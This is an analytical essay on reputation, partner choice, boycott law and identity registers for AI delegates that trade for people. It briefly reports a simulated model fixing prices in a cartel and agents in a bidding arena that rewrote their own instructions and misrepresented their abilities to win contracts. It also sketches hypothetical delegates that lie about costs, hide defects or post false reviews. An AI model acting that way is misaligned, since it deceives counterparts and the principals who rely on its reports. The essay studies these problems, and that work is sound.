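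The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean with roots in North Africa, may have found a way round this. They shipped goods to overseas agents. An agent in Sicily could sell a cargo, report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The economic historian Avner Greif studied the traders' letters, which survived in a Cairo synagogue. He argued in papers of 1989 and 1993 that they shared news of cheating and that none of them would hire an agent who had cheated any of them.

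Greif's model also explains why a merchant would refuse to hire an agent who had cheated someone else. An agent with a clean record can expect work from other merchants if his present job ends for some innocent reason, so he has more to gain by staying honest. An agent whom everyone shuns has no such prospects, so it would take higher pay to keep him honest. Even a merchant with no wish to punish anyone therefore does better to hire someone else. This reasoning holds only if the other merchants do shun the cheat. If they don't, he has as much to lose as any other agent, and a merchant might as well hire him.

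Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed the history in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They reread the letters and found little evidence of a boycott by the whole group. In their account, the merchants relied on both courts and ordinary business relationships, and also dealt with outsiders. Greif defended his reading the same year. The dispute is hard to settle because a threat that works is rarely carried out, so it leaves few traces in letters. The model's logic holds either way, but the Maghribi traders are not secure proof that refusal can replace courts.

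### When the law forbids a boycott

Merchants who did today what Greif describes could break competition law. In the United States, a firm may generally decide on its own whom to deal with, as the Supreme Court stated in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). But an agreement among competitors to refuse someone can be illegal, and a good motive does not excuse it. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Court held the boycott unlawful even assuming the copying was itself a legal wrong.

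Later decisions softened this somewhat. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), courts condemn a joint exclusion without a detailed inquiry mainly when the group has market power or controls something rivals need to compete. Otherwise they weigh the exclusion's effects. Effective boycotts therefore carry the greatest legal risk, because the refusers need a large share of the exploiter's trade to change its behaviour. European law similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and can limit refusals by a single dominant firm.

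Sharing facts about a counterpart is safer for competitors than agreeing on how to treat it. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed manufacturers to exchange information that helped them avoid fraud by contractors. Sellers' delegates could probably likewise pool reports about an exploitative counterpart, provided each firm made its own decision. If competitors all set their delegates to refuse anyone on a common list, a court could well infer an agreement, and anyone listed by mistake would be refused by all of them at once.

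### Few providers behind many delegates

A market can have many sellers and still offer few real alternatives if their delegates run on the same models. In the example with uncertain sellers, suppose 80 percent of the other sellers appear fair. If they all are, the buyer will leave the exploiter when trying another seller costs less than $12. But if half of them use the exploiter's model and would behave as it does, only 40 percent are fair, and the limit drops to $6. One bad experience should make the buyer more pessimistic about every seller with the same model.

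Delegates can also remove a buyer's alternatives by fixing prices, as Claude Fable 5 did in Andon Labs' simulation. A buyer who faces a cartel can't get a better offer elsewhere, however well the buyer's own delegate searches.

### Companies that refuse all outside agents

The most prominent refusals of AI agents so far have come from large companies that turn away their customers' delegates. These companies mostly refuse agents as a class, regardless of what the individual agent has done.

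Amazon has gone furthest in refusing agents. In November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can log into a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said that Perplexity had concealed the agent and ignored requests to stop. A judge barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The appeals court reasoned that, under the federal anti-hacking law, the users had accessed Amazon, not Perplexity (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). It also found that a ban would harm consumer choice (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Claims based on Amazon's terms of use remained open, and Amazon filed an amended complaint in September (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

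That same month, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that shops and makes bookings for its user. Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse out of its store, and when Meta declined, Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

United Airlines followed on 11 November. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that any AI agent that searches or buys on United's site now needs written permission, and that United has not yet approved any outside agent. The rule applies even if a person approves every step. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, it also covers travel agencies, and United says it will cancel bookings that break it.

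Delta Air Lines presents itself as more open. It told reporters that it supports some dealings with assistants that can properly authenticate themselves, and that passengers remain responsible for what an assistant books, according to news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung*. In an interview reported in Shaikh's *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*, its chief executive says that Delta can recognise agents and will answer their fare enquiries, but will let an agent do only what Delta knows the customer wants. The practical difference from United is smaller than these statements suggest, because Delta has no system through which outside agents can book on its website, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026).

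### Bad conduct or a threat to business

The companies have some legitimate complaints about how agents behave. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Meta gave no notice, that Muse does not identify itself when it browses, and that it appears to store customers' login details. Meta replies that Muse can use stored credentials without seeing them, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026). United also warns of exposed credentials and unintended purchases. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Muse once leaked a user's address online. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that move money with shared passwords.

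One way to separate the motives is to ask whether an agent could gain access by behaving well. Identifying itself would not be enough at Amazon, whose robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may read, bars 99 agents by name from the entire site, including Google's shopping agent. Amazon wants outside agents to stay away until a store opts in. Its own Buy for Me feature, which buys from other brands' websites, does identify itself but includes brands unless they opt out.

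*Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the two main issues in the talks are advertising and search results. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, and an agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the ads. The focus on these issues suggests that login details are not the chief concern.

United's stated reasons only partly support its rule. It says that only a person can declare at check-in that a bag contains no explosives, which is a reason to keep agents out of check-in but not out of booking. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said he doesn't want "another middleman". JetBlue's president told Reuters that airlines worry agents will eventually ask for payment, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). In CBS News's *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights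 on behalf of travelers*, an analyst also pointed to the cost of handling a surge of automated searches, which is a fair complaint even about an honest agent.

So security probably explains part of the bans, but their breadth makes more sense as a way to protect the companies' direct hold on their customers. United has also encouraged others to consider similar measures, according to Scripps News' *United Airlines blocks AI assistants from booking flights*. Rivals who coordinated their bans would face the boycott rules described above, though public encouragement alone is not an agreement.

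Whatever the motive, a ban on all agents does little to encourage fair dealing, because it treats honest and dishonest agents alike. It can even reward concealment, since Amazon refuses an agent that announces itself but lets in one that looks like an ordinary customer until somebody notices. A policy like the one Delta describes, which admits agents that authenticate themselves, at least gives agents a reason to be recognisable.

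Blanket bans on delegates can also weaken buyers' position. Suppose a delegate can find and check the $60 seller for $1, while doing so by hand would take $16 worth of the buyer's time. With the delegate, the buyer leaves the $75 exploiter. If the $60 seller's platform bars the delegate, the buyer stays with the exploiter, because switching would save only $15.

For now, refusing agents costs these companies little. In the week of Halloween, agents accounted for 500 Uber Eats orders and four rides, out of 320 million trips and deliveries on Uber. As delegates bring more trade, companies that refuse them could lose more sales to those that accept them. By October more than 10 million people had set up Muse. Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* reports that Meta already has partnerships with Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify, so Muse's users have other places to shop while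 Amazon negotiates.

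## Competition to be the more generous partner

A buyer leaving a seller that cheats only needs to find an honest one. But when several honest sellers want the same buyer, the buyer may choose whichever treats its customers best, which gives sellers a reason to do more than avoid cheating. Biologists use the term *competitive altruism* for this rivalry to appear more generous than others in order to be chosen as a partner.

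*Competitive altruism* (Roberts, 1998) extends models of reciprocity by assuming that individuals differ in generosity and can choose their partners. They watch how others behave and prefer those who give most, since a generous partner will probably be generous to them too. Generous individuals get the most offers and can be selective, so they tend to pair up with each other, leaving less generous partners for everyone else. Anyone slightly more generous than a rival can therefore get a better partner. Because the rival has the same incentive, generosity can escalate.

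Suppose three pump sellers all disclose leaks. The second also refunds faulty pumps, and the third refunds them and pays the return postage. Under simple standing, all three have equally good reputations, so the extra generosity gives a seller no advantage. With partner choice, the seller that pays the postage attracts customers from the other two. Hammerstein and Noë describe this as competing to be the best Samaritan on the block, since being a good one is no longer enough.

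The chooser also gives up less to reward a helper. In the donation game, somebody has to give up c to do so. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that a chooser doesn't have to repay the helper at all, because a profitable partnership can be reward enough.

Ordinary price competition can also push people to make more generous offers, but it doesn't need reputation. In an experiment by Alvin Roth and colleagues, several people made offers to a recipient who could accept only one, and the offers rose quickly. Reputation wasn't needed because the recipient could see every offer before choosing. Competitive altruism matters for conduct that an offer doesn't show, such as whether a seller will fix a fault after the buyer has paid.

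### Whether people compete in generosity

Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, had pairs of adults contribute between $0 and $10 each in a game that doubled contributions. A third person then joined one of the two for another game. In two versions, chance decided the pairing, and the newcomer knew what each player had given in only one of them. In a third version, the newcomer knew and could choose. People gave more when the newcomer could choose, and newcomers tended to choose the more generous player.

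Sylwester and Roberts, in *Cooperators benefit through reputation-based partner choice in economic games* (2010), found that people who gave more in a group game were more popular as partners for a later two-person game, and gained more from better partners than they had given. Esther Herrmann and colleagues found a similar response to partner choice in eight-year-olds but not in five-year-olds.

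A much larger study did not reproduce the escalation. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, recruited 2,253 people online. Of these, 902 each received 50 cents and could spend up to 45 cents on helping someone who had received an unfair share of money, or on punishing the person responsible. Some knew that a bystander would see their decision, and some also knew that the bystander would use it to choose between them and a rival. The bystander could then send any part of 30 cents to the chosen person. The amount sent was tripled, and the recipient decided how much to return.

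People spent about 5 cents more when a bystander would see their decision than when nobody would. When the bystander could also choose, they spent about 8 cents more, but the 3-cent difference was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.19). Yet when two potential helpers had given different amounts, bystanders chose the more generous one 63 times out of 65. This was the right choice, because people who gave more also returned more. Bystanders found punishment a less persuasive signal, choosing the heavier punisher only 36 times out of 56.

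The choosers behaved as Roberts's theory predicts, but the candidates may not have realised how much their generosity counted. Bystanders sent 18 cents on average, which tripled to 54, and recipients kept about two thirds, so being chosen was worth about 36 cents. Batistoni and colleagues suggest that competition was weaker because this reward was uncertain, whereas the chosen players in the two earlier studies received fresh money for the next game. A delegate that can estimate such rewards might compete harder than these participants did.

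Competition doesn't always require that kind of calculation. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), two chimpanzees offered grapes to a third, who could accept only one offer. The proposers often raised their offers after a rejection. They were more likely to end a session with a higher offer than they began with when they had a rival (57 percent) than when they didn't (37 percent). But their average offers were no higher with a rival, because they started lower.

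### When a concession pays for itself

Suppose a delegate makes 8 sales a month, each creating a surplus of $10, and keeps the full $80 for its principal. If it instead gives the buyer $3 of each surplus, perhaps by replacing parts that fail after the sale, it keeps $7 per sale. The concession pays if it raises monthly sales to 12, which earns $84, but not if it raises them only to 11, which earns $77.

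If the delegate goes from earning $10 a sale to $7, it needs about 43 percent more sales to earn the same total. Each further concession is harder to recover. Going from $7 to $4 would require 75 percent more sales, or 21 instead of 12 to earn $84.

The calculation assumes that future buyers learn about the concession and see it as generosity rather than as a sign that the goods are poor. It also assumes that four more buyers exist and that the delegate has the stock and time to serve them. For example, a baker who already sells every loaf gains no sales by being more generous.

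The effect of a concession also depends on where the extra buyers come from. If all four leave one rival that also had 8 sales, the rival falls to 4 sales and $40. It can win them back by matching the concession, which raises its earnings to $56. Both sellers then have 8 sales at $7 and are worse off than before, while their buyers gain $48 in total. Suppose that from then on, conceding $1 more than the rival always attracts four of its buyers. Each seller then has a reason to concede more until both keep $3 a sale, when the extra sales would only just make up for conceding another dollar. Sellers now have to make concessions to stay in business, and doing so no longer earns either of them more than they had at the start.

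### How the rivalry goes wrong

Partner choice can make people less helpful when nobody is watching, because they have less reason to make sacrifices to protect a partner who is easy to replace. The model in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* gives this result under several sets of assumptions. It also predicts that partners may leave just when someone most needs help. For example, if a supplier's warehouse floods, every delegate with a spotless public record might move its orders elsewhere.

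Candidates can also choose generous acts for their visibility. A delegate might give $3 refunds on small sales, where customers write reviews, and recover the money by hiding a defect in a large one. People partly allow for this. Barclay and Willer found that people were more sceptical of generosity when a false display could bring a large benefit. In *Maimonides’ Ladder*, by De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues, participants judged a gift more charitable when neither the donor nor the recipient knew who the other was. But a seller can't win customers through anonymous generosity, so some doubt about its motives is unavoidable.

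Delegates may also find it easier to damage a generous rival than to match its generosity. Aleta Pleasant and Pat Barclay tested this in *Why Hate the Good Guy?* (2018), using a group game in which players could pay to punish each other. Participants punished cooperative players more when competing for a place in a later game. Delegates could damage rivals by posting false reviews or spreading the idea that a generous offer must be a trick.

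Whether escalation is wasteful depends on who receives the money. A concession within a sale goes to the buyer, and only the seller that makes the sale pays it, whereas losing sellers also pay for displays made to attract buyers. Suppose two delegates compete for a contract worth $20, and the customer picks whichever has spent more on public gestures. In the standard analysis of such contests, the two together spend the contract's entire value on average. That money benefits a charity if the gestures are donations, but it is wasted if they are elaborate ethics reports that nobody reads.

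### What keeps a display honest

The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that costly displays can be believable because of their cost. In *Signalling Among Relatives. I. When is signalling too costly?*, Bergstrom and Lachmann summarise his handicap principle as the idea that a signal can be honest if it is more costly for less desirable signallers to send. Signals can also be honest when the cost is the same for everyone but honest signallers gain more from being believed.

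Suppose a fair seller expects to earn $70 from a satisfied customer, $7 on each of ten sales. An exploiter can take $25 from the same customer once, after which the customer leaves. A display that costs $40 would leave the fair seller with a gain of $30 and the exploiter with a loss of $15. Any display that costs between $25 and $70 would separate the two, because only the fair seller would profit from it. If the exploiter could take $80 in a single sale, it could afford to spend more on a display than the fair seller, and no display would separate them.

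An honest sender doesn't have to waste money if a false signal would be expensive. Suppose a seller promises $40 if a pump leaks within a month. If one pump in a hundred leaks, the promise costs an honest seller 40 cents a sale. A seller that conceals leaks in half its pumps would pay $20 a sale. The guarantee is therefore a better signal than a gift of the same value, but only if the buyer can collect, perhaps from a deposit held by a third party.

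Friendly language from a delegate is poor evidence by this standard. A language model can produce a warm greeting or a statement of principles for a fraction of a cent, whether it has been instructed to deal fairly or to defraud, while refunds and deposits cost real money. If outsiders could verify an agent's dispositions directly, fair delegates would need to offer fewer refunds and deposits to show that they are fair.

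### Principals choose too

A person who gives money away to attract better partners bears the cost and gets the benefit. A delegate gives away its principal's money, and the principal decides whether to keep using the delegate. Counterparts prefer a delegate that concedes more, while the principal wants one that concedes only as much as is profitable.

Even when generosity pays, the principal may not notice. In the example with 12 sales, the generous delegate brings in $84 instead of $80, a difference that ordinary monthly variation could easily hide. But the principal can see on every invoice that the delegate gave up $3.

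A principal with only one thing to sell has a stronger objection. If a delegate's concession on a used car improves its reputation, the benefit goes to whoever uses that delegate next. Each such principal would like the delegate to be known for fairness but to bargain harder in their own sale. In a single sale, a generous delegate is worth using only if it makes the sale at least 43 percent more likely, for instance because buyers recognise its type and refuse to deal with harder bargainers.

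The provider's fee can create the opposite problem, because a provider paid per sale can gain when its delegate is generous at the principal's expense. If the $3 concession raises sales from 8 to 11, the principal loses $3 overall, but a provider that charges $1 a sale earns $11 instead of $8. Human agents face a similar conflict. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found in 2008 that American estate agents sold their own homes for about 3.7 percent more than their clients' comparable homes, and left them on the market about nine and a half days longer.

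Pilgrim and colleagues show that selecting agents by profit can change them without anyone intending it. In the market versions of their arithmetic experiment, variants of the most profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent when agents paid fines for wrong answers, but fell from 37 to 10 percent when they paid only for the length of their output, because shorter answers were more often wrong. If principals keep the delegates with the highest profit per sale, fairness could decline in the same way. Selecting for repeat custom might preserve it, though nobody has shown this for bargaining.

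### Whether generous delegates would be chosen

AI delegates may have to be more generous than people to win the same partners. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied 2,234 people in groups of three, where any two or all three members could agree on how to divide 12 points. Players saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI", although everyone was human. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 percent less. They were part of the final agreement in 83.5 percent of rounds, compared with 88.2 percent for players labelled human, but most of the earnings gap came from smaller shares when they were included. Describing the AI as acting for a human made little difference.

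People may also take advantage of a generous machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reviews experiments in which people were more willing to exploit machine partners than human ones and felt less guilty about it. But the effect isn't fixed. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), Yaomin Jiang and colleagues let people choose between humans and more prosocial bots that ran on a language model. Labelling the bots made people less likely to choose them at first, but it then helped people learn how the bots behaved, and the bots gradually overtook the humans as preferred partners. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) found that people's choices among AI partners depended on how warm the agents seemed, as well as on the points they earned together.

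AI counterparts may reward generosity less. In the reputation games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, language models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. The models were assigned their partners rather than choosing them, but if buyers' delegates respond the same way, a delegate with a record of generosity could fare worse than one with no record.

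No published experiment appears to have had AI delegates compete for counterparts by being generous while principals choose among the delegates. Pilgrim and colleagues describe the nearest result, which comes from a bidding arena that Ying and colleagues built in 2026. As they competed to be chosen, agents that could rewrite their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

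Providers could nonetheless compete on cooperativeness if it brought their users more business. A provider might advertise that counterparts accept its delegate's offers more often, or come back more often, and charge users for the extra profit. To keep that reputation, it would have to stop individual users from turning off the delegate's fairness, and it would lose customers who want that option.

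Demanding counterparts may do more than generous delegates to get such a market started. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models people who divide money with each other and with AI agents, and who tend to copy whoever earns more. When that tendency is strong, AI agents that make offers do not spread fairness, but AI agents that receive offers and can reject them still do if there are enough of them.

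## Whether reputation belongs to the model, the provider or the person represented

Suppose a shopper finds out that a bakery's AI delegate lied about the bakery's lowest price. The shopper could report the bakery, the company that supplied the model, the model itself, the bakery's exact configuration, or only the conversation in which the delegate lied. Other buyers would be warned about something different in each case.

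*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for every *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The ID would work like an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aircraft and leads to its maintenance and incident history. It could also link to incidents recorded for a larger unit, such as one user, one dated version of a model, or every instance whose instructions share some feature. Adding the provider gives five main units that a record could attach to.

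| Unit | What its record predicts | Who can change the conduct | Who loses if the record is bad | How long the unit lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | The rest of the same conversation or job | The user, or an attacker who hijacks it | Hardly anyone, because the user can start another | Minutes to months |
| Configuration | How any copy with the same set-up will act | The principal and the provider | The principal, until it changes the set-up | Until somebody changes a part of it |
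| Model version | Tendencies shared by all delegates on that version | The provider | The provider and every principal using the version | Often months |
| Provider | How carefully it trains, tests and polices delegates | The provider's management | The provider and all its customers | Years |
| Principal | What it asks delegates to do, and whether it puts harm right | The principal | The principal | Years or decades |

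A record for a single instance is most useful while something is going wrong. If an agent starts flooding several websites with spam, each site can report the same ID, and the company running the agent can shut it down. Chan and colleagues also want IDs to link an agent to any others it creates. Otherwise somebody could spread a phone scam over a hundred sub-agents, each with a short and innocent-looking history. A user can easily evade these links by copying a conversation into a new session.

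The configuration predicts conduct most closely, but it is hard to define because it includes memory and so, strictly speaking, changes with every conversation. A usable record has to treat slightly different configurations as the same one, and somebody has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore.

### Copies, updates and new instructions

Copies of a delegate with the same configuration share their dispositions, so it makes sense to pool their records. Two people trained by the same firm may differ in honesty, so it can be unfair to judge one by the other. Suppose a configuration cheats in 1 percent of sales, and 1,000 copies make ten sales each. About 90 percent of the copies will have no cheating on their individual records (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), but the pooled record will contain about 100 cases in 10,000 sales.

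Pooling reputation by model version is cruder, because principals give their delegates different instructions, but it can still be informative. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents traded goods for people, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

An update can make the pooled history obsolete. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) compares two versions of a deterministic credit-scoring model, one based on 5,808 loan records and an update based on 7,745. A lender that kept only the update could not reproduce some of its past decisions, so a change of version alone can alter decisions. A credit model is much simpler than a bargaining delegate, though, and nobody appears to have measured how much of a delegate's record still applies after an update.

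Suppose the bakery's delegate drew 10 complaints in 1,000 sales before an update and 5 in the 50 sales since. The combined complaint rate is 1.4 percent, although the rate since the update is 10 percent. If the register gives old sales and complaints a tenth of the weight of new ones, the combined rate rises to 4 percent. Discarding the old sales would raise it to 10 percent, but would also let a provider clear a bad record by releasing an update.

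Chan and colleagues recommend a new system identifier whenever the underlying model changes, including when a customer fine-tunes it (trains it further on the customer's own data). A fine-tuned model's identifier should link back to the original. This keeps the original model's record available without attributing it to the new one. The approach depends on providers keeping their information current, which they don't always do. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model and its risks.

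Changes to a delegate's instructions are even harder to see. The bakery could tell its delegate never to misstate a cost, collect a year of good reviews, and then delete that instruction. The names of the model, the provider and the bakery would all stay the same. Only a record tied to the configuration would show the change, and only if outsiders could verify the configuration.

### Free-riding on a shared name

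Small principals may have few reviews of their own, so counterparts will often judge their delegates by the provider's name. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; journal article 1996) studies shared names of this kind, starting from the fact that outsiders see individual conduct imperfectly. Outsiders with perfect information would not need to consider the group. If neither outsiders nor the group could see any individual conduct, no member would have a reason to protect the group's name.

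Suppose 1,000 firms of equal size run delegates under one provider's name. One firm can earn $100 by cheating, but the damage to the provider's reputation costs the 1,000 firms $10,000 in lost business, spread evenly. The cheating firm loses only $10 of this, so it gains $90 overall, while the other 999 firms lose $9,990 between them. Each firm is $90 better off cheating whatever the others do, but if every firm cheats once and the damage adds up, each gains $100 and loses $10,000.

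A firm with more than 1 percent of the business would bear over $100 of the damage, so it would have a reason to stay honest. The temptation to be dishonest is therefore greatest for small customers, and a popular provider may have many of them.

The provider has more at stake than any small customer. If it collects a tenth of its customers' profits in fees, the same incident costs the provider $1,000, so it should be willing to spend up to that amount on prevention. Tirole compares this with a car manufacturer. A buyer does not know who assembled the car and can only avoid the brand, but the manufacturer can find out who did poor work and dismiss them.

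A provider has three main ways to do the same.

- **Monitoring.** In the bread sale, a provider with access to the seller's instructions could have compared its claimed minimum of $2.30 with the true limit of $1.32. Principals may object to this inspection, however, and it is impossible when they run an open model on their own computers.
- **Contracts.** The provider can forbid deception in its terms and require a deposit that a cheat would forfeit.
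- **Expulsion.** The provider can close the cheat's account.

Suppose the provider catches one cheat in five, and expulsion costs a firm $1,000 in future profit. The expected penalty is $200, which together with the $10 share of the damage exceeds the $100 gain. But if the firm can move to another provider and lose only $300, the expected penalty falls to $60 and cheating is profitable again. A $500 deposit raises the expected penalty by $100, which is enough to deter the firm.

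The value of staying also depends on the provider's reputation. If counterparts already distrust the provider, an account may be worth only $300, and the threat of expulsion loses most of its deterrent effect. Tirole finds that a firm can therefore settle into either of two stable states. Either it has a good reputation, which members protect because it makes membership valuable, or it has a bad one, which gives them little reason to behave better.

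A group's bad reputation can also outlast the members who earned it. In Tirole's model of corruption, a single burst of cheating can lower trust permanently. Those who cheated have already damaged their own records, so they gain less from honesty and keep cheating. Outsiders can't reliably tell them from newcomers, so newcomers face suspicion too and find that honesty isn't worthwhile. When they cheat in turn, the next newcomers face the same suspicion. A short crackdown may not break the cycle.

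Tirole suggests that a firm in this position may be able to escape it only by dismissing its whole workforce, including the honest workers. An AI provider can do something similar at far lower cost by replacing the model behind every delegate at once. This works if the model caused the cheating, but if customers' instructions caused it, the cheating may continue because the provider will still have the same customers after the update.

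### When a good record is for sale

An accurate record is less informative if its owner can sell it. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers do not see when a name is sold. Firms trade names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. *Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2006) explains that this is because a good newcomer can build a reputation itself, while a bad newcomer has to buy one.

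Suppose a good name lets a seller charge $10 more per sale. An honest newcomer would need 20 sales to earn such a name, so buying one is worth $200 to it. An exploiter would make $15 more per sale, $10 from the name and $5 from cheating. If buyers take 30 sales to notice the cheating, the name is worth $450 to the exploiter, which can outbid the newcomer. If they notice after five sales, it is worth only $75. Fast detection therefore helps keep exploiters from buying up good names, as well as protecting individual buyers.

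This problem applies to ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registering agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that each registered identity is a transferable token. Ratings are filed under the agent's number, so a new owner receives them with the token, although the transfer clears the address to which customers send payments. An owner can also replace the file that describes the agent without transferring the token. Either way, the ratings can end up attached to a different agent.

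Transfers of identities happen, but they are not necessarily sales of used reputations. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses, which looks like a platform handing out identities to its users.

Unlike the sales in Tadelis's model, these transfers are public, but a name can still have value when customers know it has changed hands. Hakenes and Peitz give the example of a German doctor who retires and sells the practice. Patients know that the doctor has changed, but in the model they stay long enough to find out whether the new one is good. Good doctors pay more for good practices because they keep the most profitable patients, whereas bad doctors soon lose them. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, also finds equilibria in which competent firms set themselves apart by buying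 valuable names.

This reassurance only partly applies to delegates. Hakenes and Peitz assume that patients learn a doctor's quality after one treatment, whereas a buyer may never discover that a seller lied about its costs. An owner can also sell the company that holds a token, or hand over the private key that controls it, without a public record of the transfer. Owners can lend an ID too, although Chan and colleagues note that they may hesitate because a borrower could do lasting damage to its reputation. They consider it a harder problem when owners use an ID to buy something and then pass the purchase on, as adults sometimes do with alcohol for minors.

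One argument for letting owners sell their names is that it gives them a reason to stay honest until they leave the market. Without the option to sell, a seller about to leave normally has no reputation left to protect. In Tadelis (2001), *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. Filipovich (2000) tested the argument in several theoretical economies where buyers have imperfect information, and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse.

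A register could keep some of the benefit by showing ratings from before the latest transfer separately from later ones. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes also linking an agent's performance to its creator, while keeping the agent's identity transferable. A counterpart would then know who built the agent, but the creator's record is weak evidence of how a new owner will instruct it.

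### What the law already assigns

A cheated buyer cannot sue the delegate, because AI agents are not legal entities. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, therefore propose *identity binding*, which means verifying the identity of a person or firm and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate. The identity need not be public, since an intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action. Binding can also provide evidence that an agent made a contract on behalf of a particular person or firm.

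The law mostly holds the principal responsible for what software does on their behalf. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

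The provider is usually harder to hold liable. The buyer has no contract with it, and its contract with the principal will often limit what the principal can recover. A provider may still be liable for its own negligence or false advertising. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also treats software as a product. But it covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a shopper who overpaid for bread.

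Liability therefore often falls on a principal who may not know why the delegate lied. The fault may even lie with a more distant supplier. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes agents that rely on a model, a data supplier, a wallet operator and other agents, each of which may depend on further companies. Still, a principal that has to pay for its delegate's lies has a good reason to find out which models lie, so holding principals legally responsible can create demand for records about models and providers.

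### The case for layered records

A good reputation record has to predict conduct and give somebody a reason to improve it. A record attached to the configuration predicts best, but a configuration cannot pay compensation and may soon disappear. The principal can pay and usually lasts much longer, but its history is a poor guide to how a model it adopted last week will behave. A register can cover both by filing each dealing under every identifier that applies.

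This also helps locate the cause of a problem. The bakery's 5 complaints in 50 sales since the update could be bad luck or a real problem. If other firms on the same model version have complaints in 9 percent of 20,000 sales, the version is the likely cause, and buyers should be wary of every firm using it. If the other firms' rate is still 1 percent, the bakery's instructions or products are more suspect.

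Layered reputation also reduces free-riding. In the example with 1,000 firms, suppose counterparts can trace just 1 percent of the $10,000 loss to the firm that cheated. That firm then loses $100 directly and $9.90 as its share of the rest, which is more than it gained by cheating. The shared name can still help honest newcomers who have no record of their own.

A single combined score would lose these advantages. *Intelligent AI Delegation* instead proposes a portfolio of signed credentials, each about a particular kind of work, such as translating legal documents. It also suggests tighter limits for agents with weak credentials, such as a cap on the value of each transaction. These limits would prevent a delegate from using a good reputation earned on small sales to commit one large fraud.

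Each extra layer divides the evidence into smaller groups and adds information that someone must verify. Chan and colleagues recommend starting with uses where an AI system can have a large impact, such as big financial transactions. A shopper buying bread may need only the bakery's name and the model version, while someone buying a house would want to know the full configuration and who will pay if the delegate has lied.

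## What agent identity and payment protocols prove

A counterpart can use a record of past conduct only if it can match the record to the delegate it is dealing with. Since 2025, technology companies and card networks have published several protocols that let an agent identify itself and show that a customer has allowed it to make purchases. These protocols mainly address stolen credentials, overspending and disputed charges. They may also help against an agent that deceives its counterpart, depending on what each protocol lets the counterpart check.

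Suppose a homeowner asks her delegate to find a used pump. A shop that receives the order may want to know which agent sent it, whom the agent acts for, what it is allowed to do and how it has treated other shops.

### Signatures and credentials

A *digital signature* relies on two linked keys, which are long numbers. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that its owner signed exactly that message. If somebody changes a price in the signed message from $72 to $27, the check fails. A valid signature doesn't show that the message is true, because a shop can sign "this pump does not leak" whether or not the pump leaks.

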